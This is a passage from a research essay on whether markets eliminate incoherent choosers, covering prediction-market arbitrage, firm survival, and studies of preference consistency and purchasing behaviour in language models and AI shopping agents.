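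| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

The most active traders do best here, whereas Barber and Odean found that the most active US households did worst. Someone who makes more than 5,000 trades is probably a professional or a program, so the effect of frequent trading depends on who is trading.

The table also shows how prices can be accurate while most bettors lose. The heaviest traders do more than three quarters of the trading by value, so they influence prices most. Accurate traders can therefore set prices, as the market selection hypothesis predicts, even if less accurate traders stay in the market.

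Casual bettors may even lose more when skilled traders can compete freely. Finance Magnates' *Only $500K+ Traders Make Money on Prediction Markets, Report Finds* gives a median return of −8% for prediction market users between July 2025 and March 2026, compared with −5% for customers of sports bookmakers. Bookmakers can restrict customers who keep winning, whereas prediction markets match users with each other, so professionals can bet against beginners. Other differences between the two groups of customers may also contribute to the gap.

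### When prices form a Dutch book

Prediction markets also provide the clearest real examples of Dutch books. Polymarket runs a separate market for each candidate in an election. A YES share pays $1 if the candidate wins, and a NO share pays $1 if she doesn't. Exactly one candidate will win, so the YES prices should add up to $1. But because people trade each candidate separately, the total can be higher or lower.

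Suppose YES costs $0.50 for candidate A, $0.40 for B and $0.15 for C, which adds up to $1.05. If we ignore fees and the gap between buying and selling prices, NO costs $0.50 for A and $0.60 for B. A trader buys both NO shares for $1.10. As Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, explain, these shares are worth exactly as much as $1 in cash plus a YES share in C:

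| Winner | NO on A | NO on B | Both NO shares | $1 plus YES on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| B | $1 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| C | $1 | $1 | $2 | $2 |

Polymarket lets the trader swap one for the other immediately. She receives $1 and a YES share in C, then sells the share for $0.15, making a $0.05 profit. With 1,000 shares of each, she would spend $1,100 and make a $50 profit. She doesn't need an opinion about who will win. This is arbitrage, a riskless profit from inconsistent prices, provided she can complete all the trades before the prices change.

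When the YES prices for all the candidates in an election add up to less than $1, a trader can buy one contract on each candidate, but she has to wait for the result to collect her dollar. If the total is $0.97 and the election is a year away, she earns about 3%, which may be no better than a savings account. A total slightly below $1 is therefore not always a mistake.

The bettors in this example may each be coherent even though the prices are not. Suppose three people each favour a different candidate, giving their favourite a probability of 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each. Each person's probabilities add up to 1, and each buys a YES share in their favourite for $0.40, which they think is a fair price. A trader who sells them these shares collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whoever wins. The bettors are certain to lose $0.20 as a group, but no individual bettor is certain to lose. Market prices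 can therefore allow a Dutch book that no single participant would accept, just as pooled households can look inconsistent when each one is consistent.

### How much arbitrageurs make

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri et al., 2025) estimated that traders made about $40 million from arbitrage in Polymarket contracts that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. About $29 million came from sets of competing outcomes, such as three candidates in a race, and most of that came from buying NO shares. Another $10.6 million came from single questions whose YES and NO prices didn't add up to $1. The most successful account made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions.

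In the most extreme case, one user made $58,983 by buying both YES and NO on the same question for less than $0.02 each. Each pair cost less than $0.04 and was certain to pay $1, so the user must have spent under $2,500.

This may not have been a Dutch book. Saguillo and colleagues treat purchases within about an hour as parts of the same trade. If news moved the price of YES from $0.02 to $0.98 in that hour, someone could have bought YES before the news and NO after it. That buyer would have made almost as much as if both had been cheap at once, but the two prices would have added up to $1 throughout, and the first purchase would have been risky.

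Gebele and colleagues doubt that lasting mismatches between YES and NO prices on one question exist. Polymarket treats an offer to buy YES at $0.40 as an offer to sell NO at $0.60, so the two sets of prices mirror each other. In a week of data with 308 million messages, Gebele and colleagues found only 20 isolated mismatches, which they attribute to errors in the data feed.

They also made a much stricter count of arbitrage between outcomes, including only cases where a trader swapped NO shares within about ten seconds of buying them or assembled a complete set of shares within ten minutes. This gave $291,424 for the same year, about 1% of the earlier $29 million. The strict rules will miss some slower arbitrage, so the true figure could lie anywhere between the two. Across their full dataset, which extends beyond that year, the total was $1.12 million.

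The median profit from a swap was about $1 until July 2024, fell to about $0.20 later that year and in 2025, and was about $0.08 by early 2026. Competition among traders to exploit the same incoherent prices probably contributed to this decline, and changes in the markets themselves may have too.

Mispricing is much more common where traders can't collect their profit immediately. Gebele and colleagues examined order books from April and May 2026 and found 36 episodes that traders could exploit with an immediate swap, and 2,098 that would have required the opposite swap, which Polymarket doesn't offer. Some of these gaps stayed open for most of an hour or longer.

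Basketball betting leaves even less room for arbitrage. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) examined 75 million price snapshots from 173 games and found only seven usable cases in which the two sides of a bet could be bought together for less than $1 or sold together for more. The median case lasted 3.6 seconds, and a trader who put up to $100 into each would have made $210 in total. Cheng and colleagues checked prices only every few seconds, so they will have missed shorter cases.

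Inconsistencies between related bets were more common. A team can't win by two points without winning, so a bet on the two-point win should never cost more than a bet on the win. Cheng and colleagues found 290 violations that a trader could exploit, with a median return of about 1%. In most of them, the trader could buy only about 15 shares on each side of the trade, for a profit of around 15 cents.

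Larger price gaps remain between platforms. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, found that prices for the same event differed by an average of 2–4%. A trader who buys YES on one platform and NO on another can't cancel the two bets against each other, so her money stays locked up until the bets are settled. She also has to check that the two bets are the same. Kalshi settles bets on New York's highest temperature with readings from Central Park, while Polymarket uses LaGuardia Airport, so different prices for those two bets would be consistent.

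Arbitrage explains only a small part of what successful bettors earn. Futurism's *Getting Hosed* cites a Wall Street Journal analysis showing that about 2,000 Polymarket accounts had made almost $500 million since November 2022. Even the highest estimate of arbitrage profits is much smaller, at $40 million in a year that included a US presidential election. Most of the winners' money probably came from better forecasts, faster reactions to news, or offering prices that less careful bettors accepted.

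## Whether badly run firms go out of business

Competition should remove bad firms faster than bad traders, because a losing trader can refill his account from his wages, while a firm has to cover its costs from sales or persuade someone to put in more money. Alchian first made the selection argument about firms.

Most of the evidence on firms concerns failures to maximise profit, which need not involve incoherence. An owner who keeps an unprofitable shop open because she enjoys running it may satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory.

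### What selection needs

In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), Winter asked what conditions selection would need to produce firms that behave as if they maximised profit. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalled that his models made Friedman's conclusion depend on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned. Selection works only if firms have stable habits, the profitable ones grow, and there is enough time.

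Selection can favour a way of doing business only if firms stick to it. Suppose a bakery's manager happens to guess the right price, and the bakery makes enough profit to open a second shop. If he guesses again next year, the larger bakery will be no better at setting prices than before. Winter argues that large firms do stick to their methods, since they mostly set prices and output by standard procedures instead of working out the best choice each time. But a procedure that earns the most in one market may do badly in another. For example, holding large stocks helps a shop when deliveries are unreliable but hurts it when borrowing is expensive.

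Economists have modelled the growth of profitable firms more fully than the other conditions. In Blume and Easley's *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), firms can grow only by reinvesting their own revenue. Among firms with the same technology and equally patient owners, only the most profitable survive. Suppose a well-run firm gets back 1.10 a year for every 1 it invests, and a badly run firm gets back 1.07. If both reinvest the same fraction of revenue, the badly run firm halves in size relative to the well-run one about every 25 years. But if the badly run firm has more patient owners, who reinvest 97% of revenue while the well-run firm reinvests 94%, it grows by 3.8% a year instead of the well-run firm's 3.4% and eventually dominates the market. Patience can offset bad management in this way, as it offset bad forecasts in the rain market.

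Outside investment weakens selection further. When investors in Blume and Easley's model can put money into any firm, selection acts on the investors. A badly run firm then closes only if its backers lose their money or change their minds. If markets are incomplete, the backers' wealth may even grow, which would let them keep the firm open indefinitely.

Lenders can also speed up a firm's exit. Heidhues and Kőszegi describe a model by Landier and Thesmar in which overoptimistic entrepreneurs choose short-term loans because they don't expect early trouble. A short-term loan lets the lender close a bad project when the first results come in. Landier and Thesmar found that more optimistic entrepreneurs do use more short-term debt, so lenders can close some of the firms whose owners are most likely to misjudge them.

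Even when the other conditions hold, selection may take too long to matter. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes models by Carroll and Harrison in which competition among organisations took a very long time to settle. In many cases, a weaker strategy that gained a large enough foothold early was never replaced. The article also summarises work by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, in which performance depends on skill and on luck that persists from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme. Over time, the best results come increasingly from luck, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

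### Which firms leave

Economists often measure a firm's productivity by its revenue, because they don't have separate data on its prices. This can make an efficient firm look inefficient. Suppose one firm makes 120 units per worker and sells them at $8 each, while another makes 100 and sells them at $10. The first firm is more efficient, but it brings in $960 per worker while the second brings in $1,000.

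Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. Efficient producers tended to charge less, so revenue hid part of their advantage. Earlier studies that measured efficiency by revenue had therefore mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand on survival, and had understated both. Efficiency helps a firm survive, but markets select for profit, so a badly run plant with strong demand may outlast a well-run one with weak demand.

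Even so, large productivity gaps persist between firms in the same industry with access to the same resources, according to a review by Syverson that Heidhues and Kőszegi cite. *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007) reports a survey of medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, France, Germany and Britain. Better-managed firms were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive, but every country had some very badly managed firms.

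Neither finding identifies a particular mistake that drove firms out. The best evidence of such a mistake comes from US telephone markets. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local markets to competition, and new firms had to decide which ones to enter. Suppose a town has enough business for two new firms. If five managers each ask only whether one new firm could profit there, all five firms will enter and lose money.

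Goldfarb and Xiao (2011) estimated how well managers anticipated their rivals. As Heidhues and Kőszegi explain, the model assigns managers to levels. A level-0 manager ignores rivals and enters most markets. A level-1 manager assumes that all rivals are at level 0, so he expects a crowd and usually stays out. A level-2 manager expects a mixture of the two and enters some of the time. If firms enter about half the markets on average, they could all be at level 2 or be a mixture of levels 0 and 1. Goldfarb and Xiao could tell these cases apart because in a mixture some firms enter nearly everywhere and others hardly anywhere.

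Managers with degrees from very good universities, or in business or economics, scored higher and chose markets with fewer competitors. By 2002, after many of the early entrants had failed, the average score was higher than in 1998. Managers may have learned in the meantime, but in data that Goldfarb and Xiao hadn't used to estimate the scores, firms whose managers scored higher also had higher revenue and were more likely to stay in business. Goldfarb and Yang found the same for internet service providers deciding whether to adopt a new technology.

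This is good evidence that competition removes some poor decision-makers, but not that it removes incoherent ones, because a level-0 manager may have coherent beliefs that leave out his rivals.

Firms can also leave the market by mistake. In a 2017 study of Texas restaurants, Goldfarb and Xiao found that inexperienced owners, unlike experienced ones, didn't allow for the weather when judging their results, so they closed too early after bad weather and too late after good weather. The error was fairly small, but Goldfarb and Xiao estimated that 83–91% of owners ignored the weather entirely. Some restaurants that close are therefore better than some that stay open, so we can't assume that every exit improves the average.

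### Mistakes that firms survive

Some Texas electricity companies made a costlier kind of mistake for years. Companies there have contracts to deliver power, and they trade with each other in a "balancing market" to meet them. Suppose a small company has promised 100 megawatt-hours, which cost it $30 each to generate. It should generate less and buy the rest if the market price is $20, and generate more and sell the extra if the price is $50. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008) found that large firms responded to prices about as well as they could, while small firms adjusted their output far too little and learned only slowly.

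The contracts help explain why such a firm survives. If customers have agreed to pay $40, the company in the example makes $10 on each of its 100 megawatt-hours even if it never trades. It fails to maximise profit, but its bids need not be incoherent, and they may not even be a mistake for the firm. Heidhues and Kőszegi report that Hortaçsu and Puller attribute such bids mainly to the cost of setting up a sophisticated bidding unit, which a small firm might never earn back. The loss to the market as a whole was significant, because costly plants kept running while cheaper ones stood idle.

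In a 2019 paper, Hortaçsu and colleagues applied a model of levels like the one used for telephone companies. They calculated that the market would become more efficient if a merger put a naive bidder's plants under a more sophisticated firm. A takeover can therefore remove bad decisions without closing any plants.

Firms learned much faster in a British market for services that keep the electricity grid's frequency stable. Doraszelski and colleagues found that early bids were far from what theory predicts for fully informed firms. Bids began to approach the prediction after a year and a half and matched it within four years. The firms corrected their bids through experience, so the error could disappear without the firms that made it going out of business.

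Oil companies also had plenty of feedback, and much more money at stake. When companies bid for drilling rights to a tract of seabed, each makes its own estimate of the tract's value. Suppose the true value is 10 and five companies estimate 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. If each bids its estimate, the winner pays 14 for something worth 10, even though the estimates are right on average. This is called the winner's curse, and a company can avoid it by bidding less than its estimate.

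Hendricks and colleagues found in 1987 that about three quarters of the firms bidding for US offshore leases would have earned more if they had cut all their bids by a constant fraction. A year later, Hendricks and Porter found that firms without a neighbouring tract, which knew less about what they were buying, lost money on average. This loss was too small to distinguish from zero, but a firm that bids well should earn enough to cover the cost of bidding.

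The winner's curse comes closer to incoherence than the other errors here. A company violates Bayes' rule if it knows its rivals have useful estimates but doesn't revise its own when it learns that theirs were all lower. If it has never considered what its rivals know, it merely has a poor model of the auction. Either way, a company that roughly breaks even on its leases can keep making the mistake as long as it has other income.

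A pricing error can survive when competitors share it. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019) found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although some stores serve much richer customers or face more competition. They estimated that chains would earn more by adjusting prices to each store. People in the industry often mentioned managers' inertia and concern for the brand's image as reasons for not doing so. A chain with one price list has stable, coherent preferences and gives up some profit, but this puts it at no disadvantage against rivals that do the same.

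League rules protect American football teams. A team has four attempts to advance ten yards. On the fourth it can kick, either to score three points or to send the ball further from its own end, or it can "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards, and risk losing the ball where it stands. Suppose a team close to the goal line is sure of three points if it kicks, and has a 3 in 7 chance of a touchdown worth seven if it doesn't. Both options are worth three points on average, but after a failed attempt the opponents start right in front of their own goal line, so the team should go for it.

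Romer (2006) found that National Football League teams were too reluctant to go for it on fourth down, which means trying to gain the remaining yards instead of kicking. Heidhues and Kőszegi say the reason is unclear. If fans blame a coach more for a failed attempt than for a cautious kick, the coach may be acting coherently in his own interest while making his team lose games. Teams have since become much more willing to go for it, without any of them having to go out of business.

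The NFL also helps its losers by giving the worst team each season the first choice of new players the next year. Massey and Thaler found in 2013 that this helps less than it appears to, because teams overvalue early choices. Players chosen early cost so much more that the first player chosen gives his team less value for money than any player chosen in the second round. But a team that overvalues early choices still keeps its place in the league, because no better-run team can enter and take it.

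### How much competition it takes

A mistake closes a firm only if it costs more than the firm's profit margin and nobody covers the difference. Suppose a firm would earn 10% of its revenue as profit if it made no mistakes, but it makes one that costs 2% of revenue each year. It still earns 8% and can carry on indefinitely. If better-run rivals enter and push prices down until the 10% falls to 1%, the same mistake produces a loss every year.

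The evidence fits this account. Poor decision-makers were more likely to fail in the telephone markets, where many new firms could enter the same town and a bad choice of town affected their main business. In Texas, bad bidders had contracts to fall back on, and football teams faced no new entrants. Bloom and Van Reenen found that bad management was more common where competition was weak, and in family firms that had passed control to the eldest son. Their comparison doesn't show how much of the link with competition is due to badly run firms leaving the market, since managers may also work harder when they have more rivals.

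Size can protect a firm even in a crowded market. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a study by Barnett (1997), who argued that institutional advantages keep large organisations alive even when they compete poorly, whereas small ones have to compete well to survive. As his argument implies, he found that large survivors put less competitive pressure on other organisations than small survivors did.

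Selection inside a large firm may favour certain biases. Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest that overconfidence can help someone win promotion to top manager. In a model by de la Rosa, a firm also gains by hiring overconfident employees, because they overvalue performance pay and so accept a lower expected wage. Competition between firms gives the owners no reason to remove a bias that saves them money.

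## How consistent the choices of language models are

Incoherence is easier to look for in a language model than in a firm or a household. Researchers can ask a model thousands of questions, changing one detail at a time, and use separate sessions so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. Models seldom form cycles when they choose between fixed options, but they often contradict themselves when researchers vary the options or ask for prices as well as choices.

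### Forced choices and fitted utilities

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented the options in both orders and recorded how often a model chose each one.

They then fitted a utility model in which the value of each outcome varies randomly from one question to the next. If outcome x has an average value of μₓ and a variance of σₓ², the model predicts that:

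probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For example, if x is worth 1 more than y on average and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x 84% of the time. If the fitted values also predict choices left out of the fitting, the language model behaves as if it had one stable ranking. These predictions became more accurate as models got larger.

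Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles by sampling sets of three outcomes. A model that chose at random would form a cycle in 25% of the sets. The largest models they tested formed cycles in less than 1%.

The 500 outcomes make about 20.7 million sets of three, so even if 0.1% of those sets were cyclic, there would be about 20,000 cycles. But to exploit one, a trader would still have to find a cycle that lasted.

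The method also can't detect every violation of the axioms. Someone who can't rank a painting against a violin violates completeness, but must still pick one when the choice is forced.

Mazeika and colleagues tested more directly whether models' choices fit expected utility, using lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Larger models came closer to valuing a lottery at the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes.

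Their results on waiting are less reassuring. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and other sums later, its answers fitted hyperbolic discounting, which can lead a chooser to reverse its plans. Suppose a chooser divides the value of any payment by 1 + 0.1n, where n is the number of months until it arrives. It values $1,000 in 12 months at about $455 and $1,080 in 13 months at about $470, so it plans to wait for the $1,080. A year later it values the same payments at $1,000 and about $982, so it takes the $1,000. GPT-4o would reverse its plans in this way only if it applied its discount curve afresh at each date, which Mazeika and colleagues didn't test.

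Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also found few cycles. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and answered with a single letter without reasoning first. All of them respected dominance, favouring a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. When they preferred a first portfolio to a second and the second to a third, eleven of the models also preferred the first to the third in at least 95.7% of cases, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 85.7%. The paper's text gives 95.7% as the lowest score, but its table includes the lower figure for Haiku.

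### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose a model would rather a town got a new library with short opening hours than a new park, and prefers a library with long hours to one with short hours. It should then also prefer the library with long hours to the park. If it picks the park instead, its preferences form a cycle.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for cycles of this kind. They used statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list to build 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one statement, ordered from least to most desirable. Each model compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. As the versions improve, the model should never choose them less often.

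On average across 16 model configurations, the share never fell in 59.5% of cases (range 10.1% to 80.1%). But when the models directly compared two versions of the same statement, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

The standard is strict, because a single small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. The trend across the versions was statistically significant in 77.2% of cases, so most models were responding to the feature but not in perfect order. The lowest score came from a version of GLM-4.5 that had completed only the first stage of training. Ajayi and colleagues calculated its shares from the probabilities it gave to each answer instead of counting 20 choices, so even a tiny dip would count against it.

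A model can also pass by never changing its answer. Rejecting all seven versions of a statement, for example, is coherent but easy. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but showed a significant trend in only 58.0% of cases, so it must have passed at least 22% of the time without a significant trend.

Ajayi and colleagues ran six models both with and without reasoning. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model passed.

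| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models much more consistent and GLM-4.5 less consistent, and it made little difference to two other models. Size didn't have the effect that Mazeika and colleagues found. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full-sized GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.0%. But companies often train small models on the output of large ones, and Ajayi and colleagues note that this makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

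Pass rates also varied by topic. With reasoning on, models passed in 89% of cases about life and species but only 39% of cases about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest the models are reproducing real disagreements in the text they learned from.

### Prices that contradict exchanges

In laboratory experiments, people often choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar conflict in six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They described a person's tastes to each model and asked for the most that person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In separate sessions, they showed the model two offers and asked how much the second offer's price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them.

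Suppose a model answers that someone would pay at most $400 for flight A and $500 for flight B. If A costs $300 and B costs $350, B is the better deal by $50, so the person would be indifferent between them if B's price rose by $50. If the model instead answers that B's price would have to fall by $20 to make the person indifferent, its answers are inconsistent by $70.

A trader could in principle collect that $70 from an agent that acted on these answers. The second answer implies that B is worth only $30 more than A. If tickets could be resold, the trader could sell the agent B for $500, take B back in exchange for A and $30, and then buy A for $400.

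Ford and colleagues called each model 4,500 times to get 48 such comparisons per model. Depending on the model, the two kinds of answer differed by more than chance in 41.7% to 87.5% of the comparisons. Usually they differed only in how much better one offer was. In one to six of the 48 comparisons per model, the two kinds of answer clearly favoured different offers.

Ford and colleagues also looked for the single set of values that best fitted each model's answers. The typical remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotel rooms. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest detected contradictions but the largest error for hotels. Its answers may have varied too much for a test with 15 repetitions to detect a steady conflict.

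These tests assume that an extra dollar matters equally to the person at every price. That may be wrong for someone on a tight budget, but the error is unlikely to explain so many conflicts. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so the results don't show whether a model is less consistent than the customer it would be shopping for.

### Random noise or several rankings

If models' contradictions were only noise around one ranking, a trader would find few patterns to exploit. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether the contradictions were only such noise, using seven open-weight models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared 50 jokes by funniness, 50 cities by population, 50 isotopes by half-life and 50 people by which one a runaway car should hit.

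Chawla and colleagues used a stricter test than counting cycles. Suppose a model chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If it has one ranking and the same amount of random noise affects every option, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. A model that did so only 65% of the time would fail the test, even though its most frequent choices form no cycle. All seven models failed more often than such noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

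Some of the failures were true cycles. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model draws on several rankings, each coherent on its own. If it ranks three jokes ABC in a third of its answers, BCA in another third and CAB in the rest, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Pooled households can look inconsistent for the same reason. In most cases, a statistical model with several rankings predicted choices left out of the fitting at least as well as a model with one ranking. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas.

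The rankings can reflect confusion about facts as well as conflicting values. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers fitted a mixture of rankings in which the most common one put Denver 41st of the 50 cities and two others, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third.

Several rankings can't explain every failure, however. Gemma 4 31B failed the test on moral dilemmas, even though a single ranking fitted its answers there. Unequal noise could also explain failures. Suppose a model values A slightly above B and B slightly above C, and its valuation of C varies a lot while the other two hardly vary. It will choose A over B almost every time but A over C only slightly more than half the time, which fails the test. The utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows for such noise, so failing Chawla and colleagues' test doesn't by itself contradict Mazeika and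 colleagues' result. A true cycle does, because under the fitted model the option with the higher average value always wins more than half the time.

### Position and irrelevant options

The layout of a menu can affect a model's choice even when the model has a stable ranking. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, nine of the twelve models nearly always picked the same position. Buchanan and Foster point out that this costs nothing when the portfolios are identical. But the same bias could decide the choice between two nearly equal portfolios.

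They also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. This changed how strongly every model favoured one of the original two, although it should have made no difference. Their index of this effect equals 1 if the odds between the original two stay the same. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920, which corresponds to multiplying or dividing the odds by about 1.2, and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122, a factor of about 15. Such shifts often leave the preferred portfolio unchanged, so they matter most when the original two are close.

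Researchers usually remove order effects before they look for cycles. Buchanan and Foster, like Mazeika and colleagues, combined answers from both orders. An agent that reads a list of products only once gets no such correction.

Researchers may also leave out the models that behave worst. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested how models choose between hotel rooms that differ in price, view and other features. The researchers dropped four smaller models for recurring problems such as always choosing the first room or apparently preferring higher prices. They reported results only for Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

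One of the four was Llama 3.1 8B, which passed in 60.0% of Ajayi and colleagues' cases. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, 99.4% of its relevant sets of three portfolios were free of cycles. These scores can't all measure one general level of coherence. Choosing between two portfolios on two numbers, with position effects removed, is a much easier test than comparing seven versions of a moral statement with 30 others, so the difference in method can explain much of the disagreement between the studies.

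### How much an arbitrageur could take from a forecaster

Most of these tests count contradictions without measuring how much money a chooser could lose through them. The nearest equivalent of the money pump index is in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), which measures the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee by trading against an AI forecaster's probabilities.

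The trades follow a logarithmic rule. Someone who moves an event's probability from f to p receives log(p/f) if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't. The arbitrageur replaces the forecaster's probabilities with consistent ones that maximize his own minimum profit.

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. The arbitrageur moves both to 0.5. Exactly one of the two will happen, so he receives log(0.5/0.6) + log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.041, whether or not it rains. If the forecaster had given 0.51 to each, the profit would be only about 0.0004, a hundred times smaller for an error ten times smaller. In the Dutch book with $1 tickets, by contrast, the profit falls only from $0.20 to $0.02. Under the logarithmic rule, the price moves against the arbitrageur as he trades, so small errors are hardly worth exploiting.

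Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters with more consistent probabilities also tended to be more accurate. Consistency is therefore useful for judging forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, although a consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong.

The measure assumes a hypothetical market in which the forecaster must trade at every probability it states, whereas the money pump index uses real purchases.

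### From answers to trades

A model's answers about what it prefers may not predict what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models. These utilities predicted, on average, 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

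Language models acting as blind judges compared 8,400 pairs of texts. Excluding ties, they preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models writing the texts were able to do better, because when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, with a clear improvement in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. They also wrote worse when winning would fund something generally harmful, so they did respond to some consequences.

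Mazeika and colleagues had found a closer link between preferences and behaviour. The largest models they tested named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when answering open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But naming a painting is a stated choice, whereas Zhou and Ackerman measured whether a preferred outcome changed the quality of other work. Zhou and Ackerman's result weakens the inference that an agent with coherent answers will pursue coherent goals. It also weakens the inference that an agent whose answers form a cycle would pay to trade around that cycle.

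None of these experiments ran a money pump. Buchanan and Foster warn that a counterparty could use one against someone who delegates a decision to a model, but none of their six tests involves a sequence of trades.

Whether a money pump would work on an AI agent could depend on the agent's memory. An agent that remembers its earlier trades might notice the pump and stop, but one that meets each offer in a new session can't notice it, and a trader could repeat a refused offer until random variation in the agent's answers led it to accept. Trials in which agents shop and bargain measure losses more directly, but an agent can lose money in them without having cyclic preferences.

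## What sellers and counterparties gain from AI agents

Consistency tests record what language models say they would choose, but researchers have also had models buy and sell, mostly in mock shops and simulated markets and sometimes with real money. Many of these agents paid more than they needed to, and some gave their stock away, but researchers reported no case of an agent losing money through a cycle of preferences. The agents lost money because they overlooked lower prices, responded to layout and wording, revealed too much or believed what customers told them.

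### Missing the cheapest of eight identical products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that shows an AI agent eight products in two rows of four. In their simplest test, the products were identical except that one was cheaper. Buying any of the other seven was a dominated choice, which an agent picking at random would make 87.5% of the time. In a similar test, one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model did not buy the best product.

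| Model | One product 1% cheaper | One product 10% cheaper | One rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7 | 32.5 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o | 25.8 | 6.8 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Newer models made far fewer mistakes about price. If the products cost $100 and one was on sale for $90, Claude Sonnet 3.5 would waste an average of $3.25 per purchase and Claude Sonnet 4 would waste nothing. But Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than its predecessor on ratings. When all eight prices differed by small random amounts, typically around 30 cents, all three Claude models missed the cheapest product 8.3% of the time.

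The models' explanations suggest several causes. Some models failed to identify that one product was cheaper, which is inattention. Others identified the lower price but treated it as a display error or a temporary discount. Some identified the best product and then bought another without giving a reason, which is the clearest case of incoherence.

### What a better position is worth

In their main experiment, Allouah and colleagues used eight different products and randomly varied their positions, badges, prices, ratings and review counts. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose a good product for a typical person. All three favoured products in the top row. If the products were equally attractive, Claude Sonnet 4 would buy the second one in the top row about 27% of the time and the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time.

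Allouah and colleagues then calculated how much a seller could raise its price after each improvement without losing sales.

| Improvement | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

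Claude Sonnet 4 would be as likely to buy a lamp for about $42 in the top row as for $20 in the bottom row. The $42 estimate is rough because the experiment rarely changed a product's price by that much.

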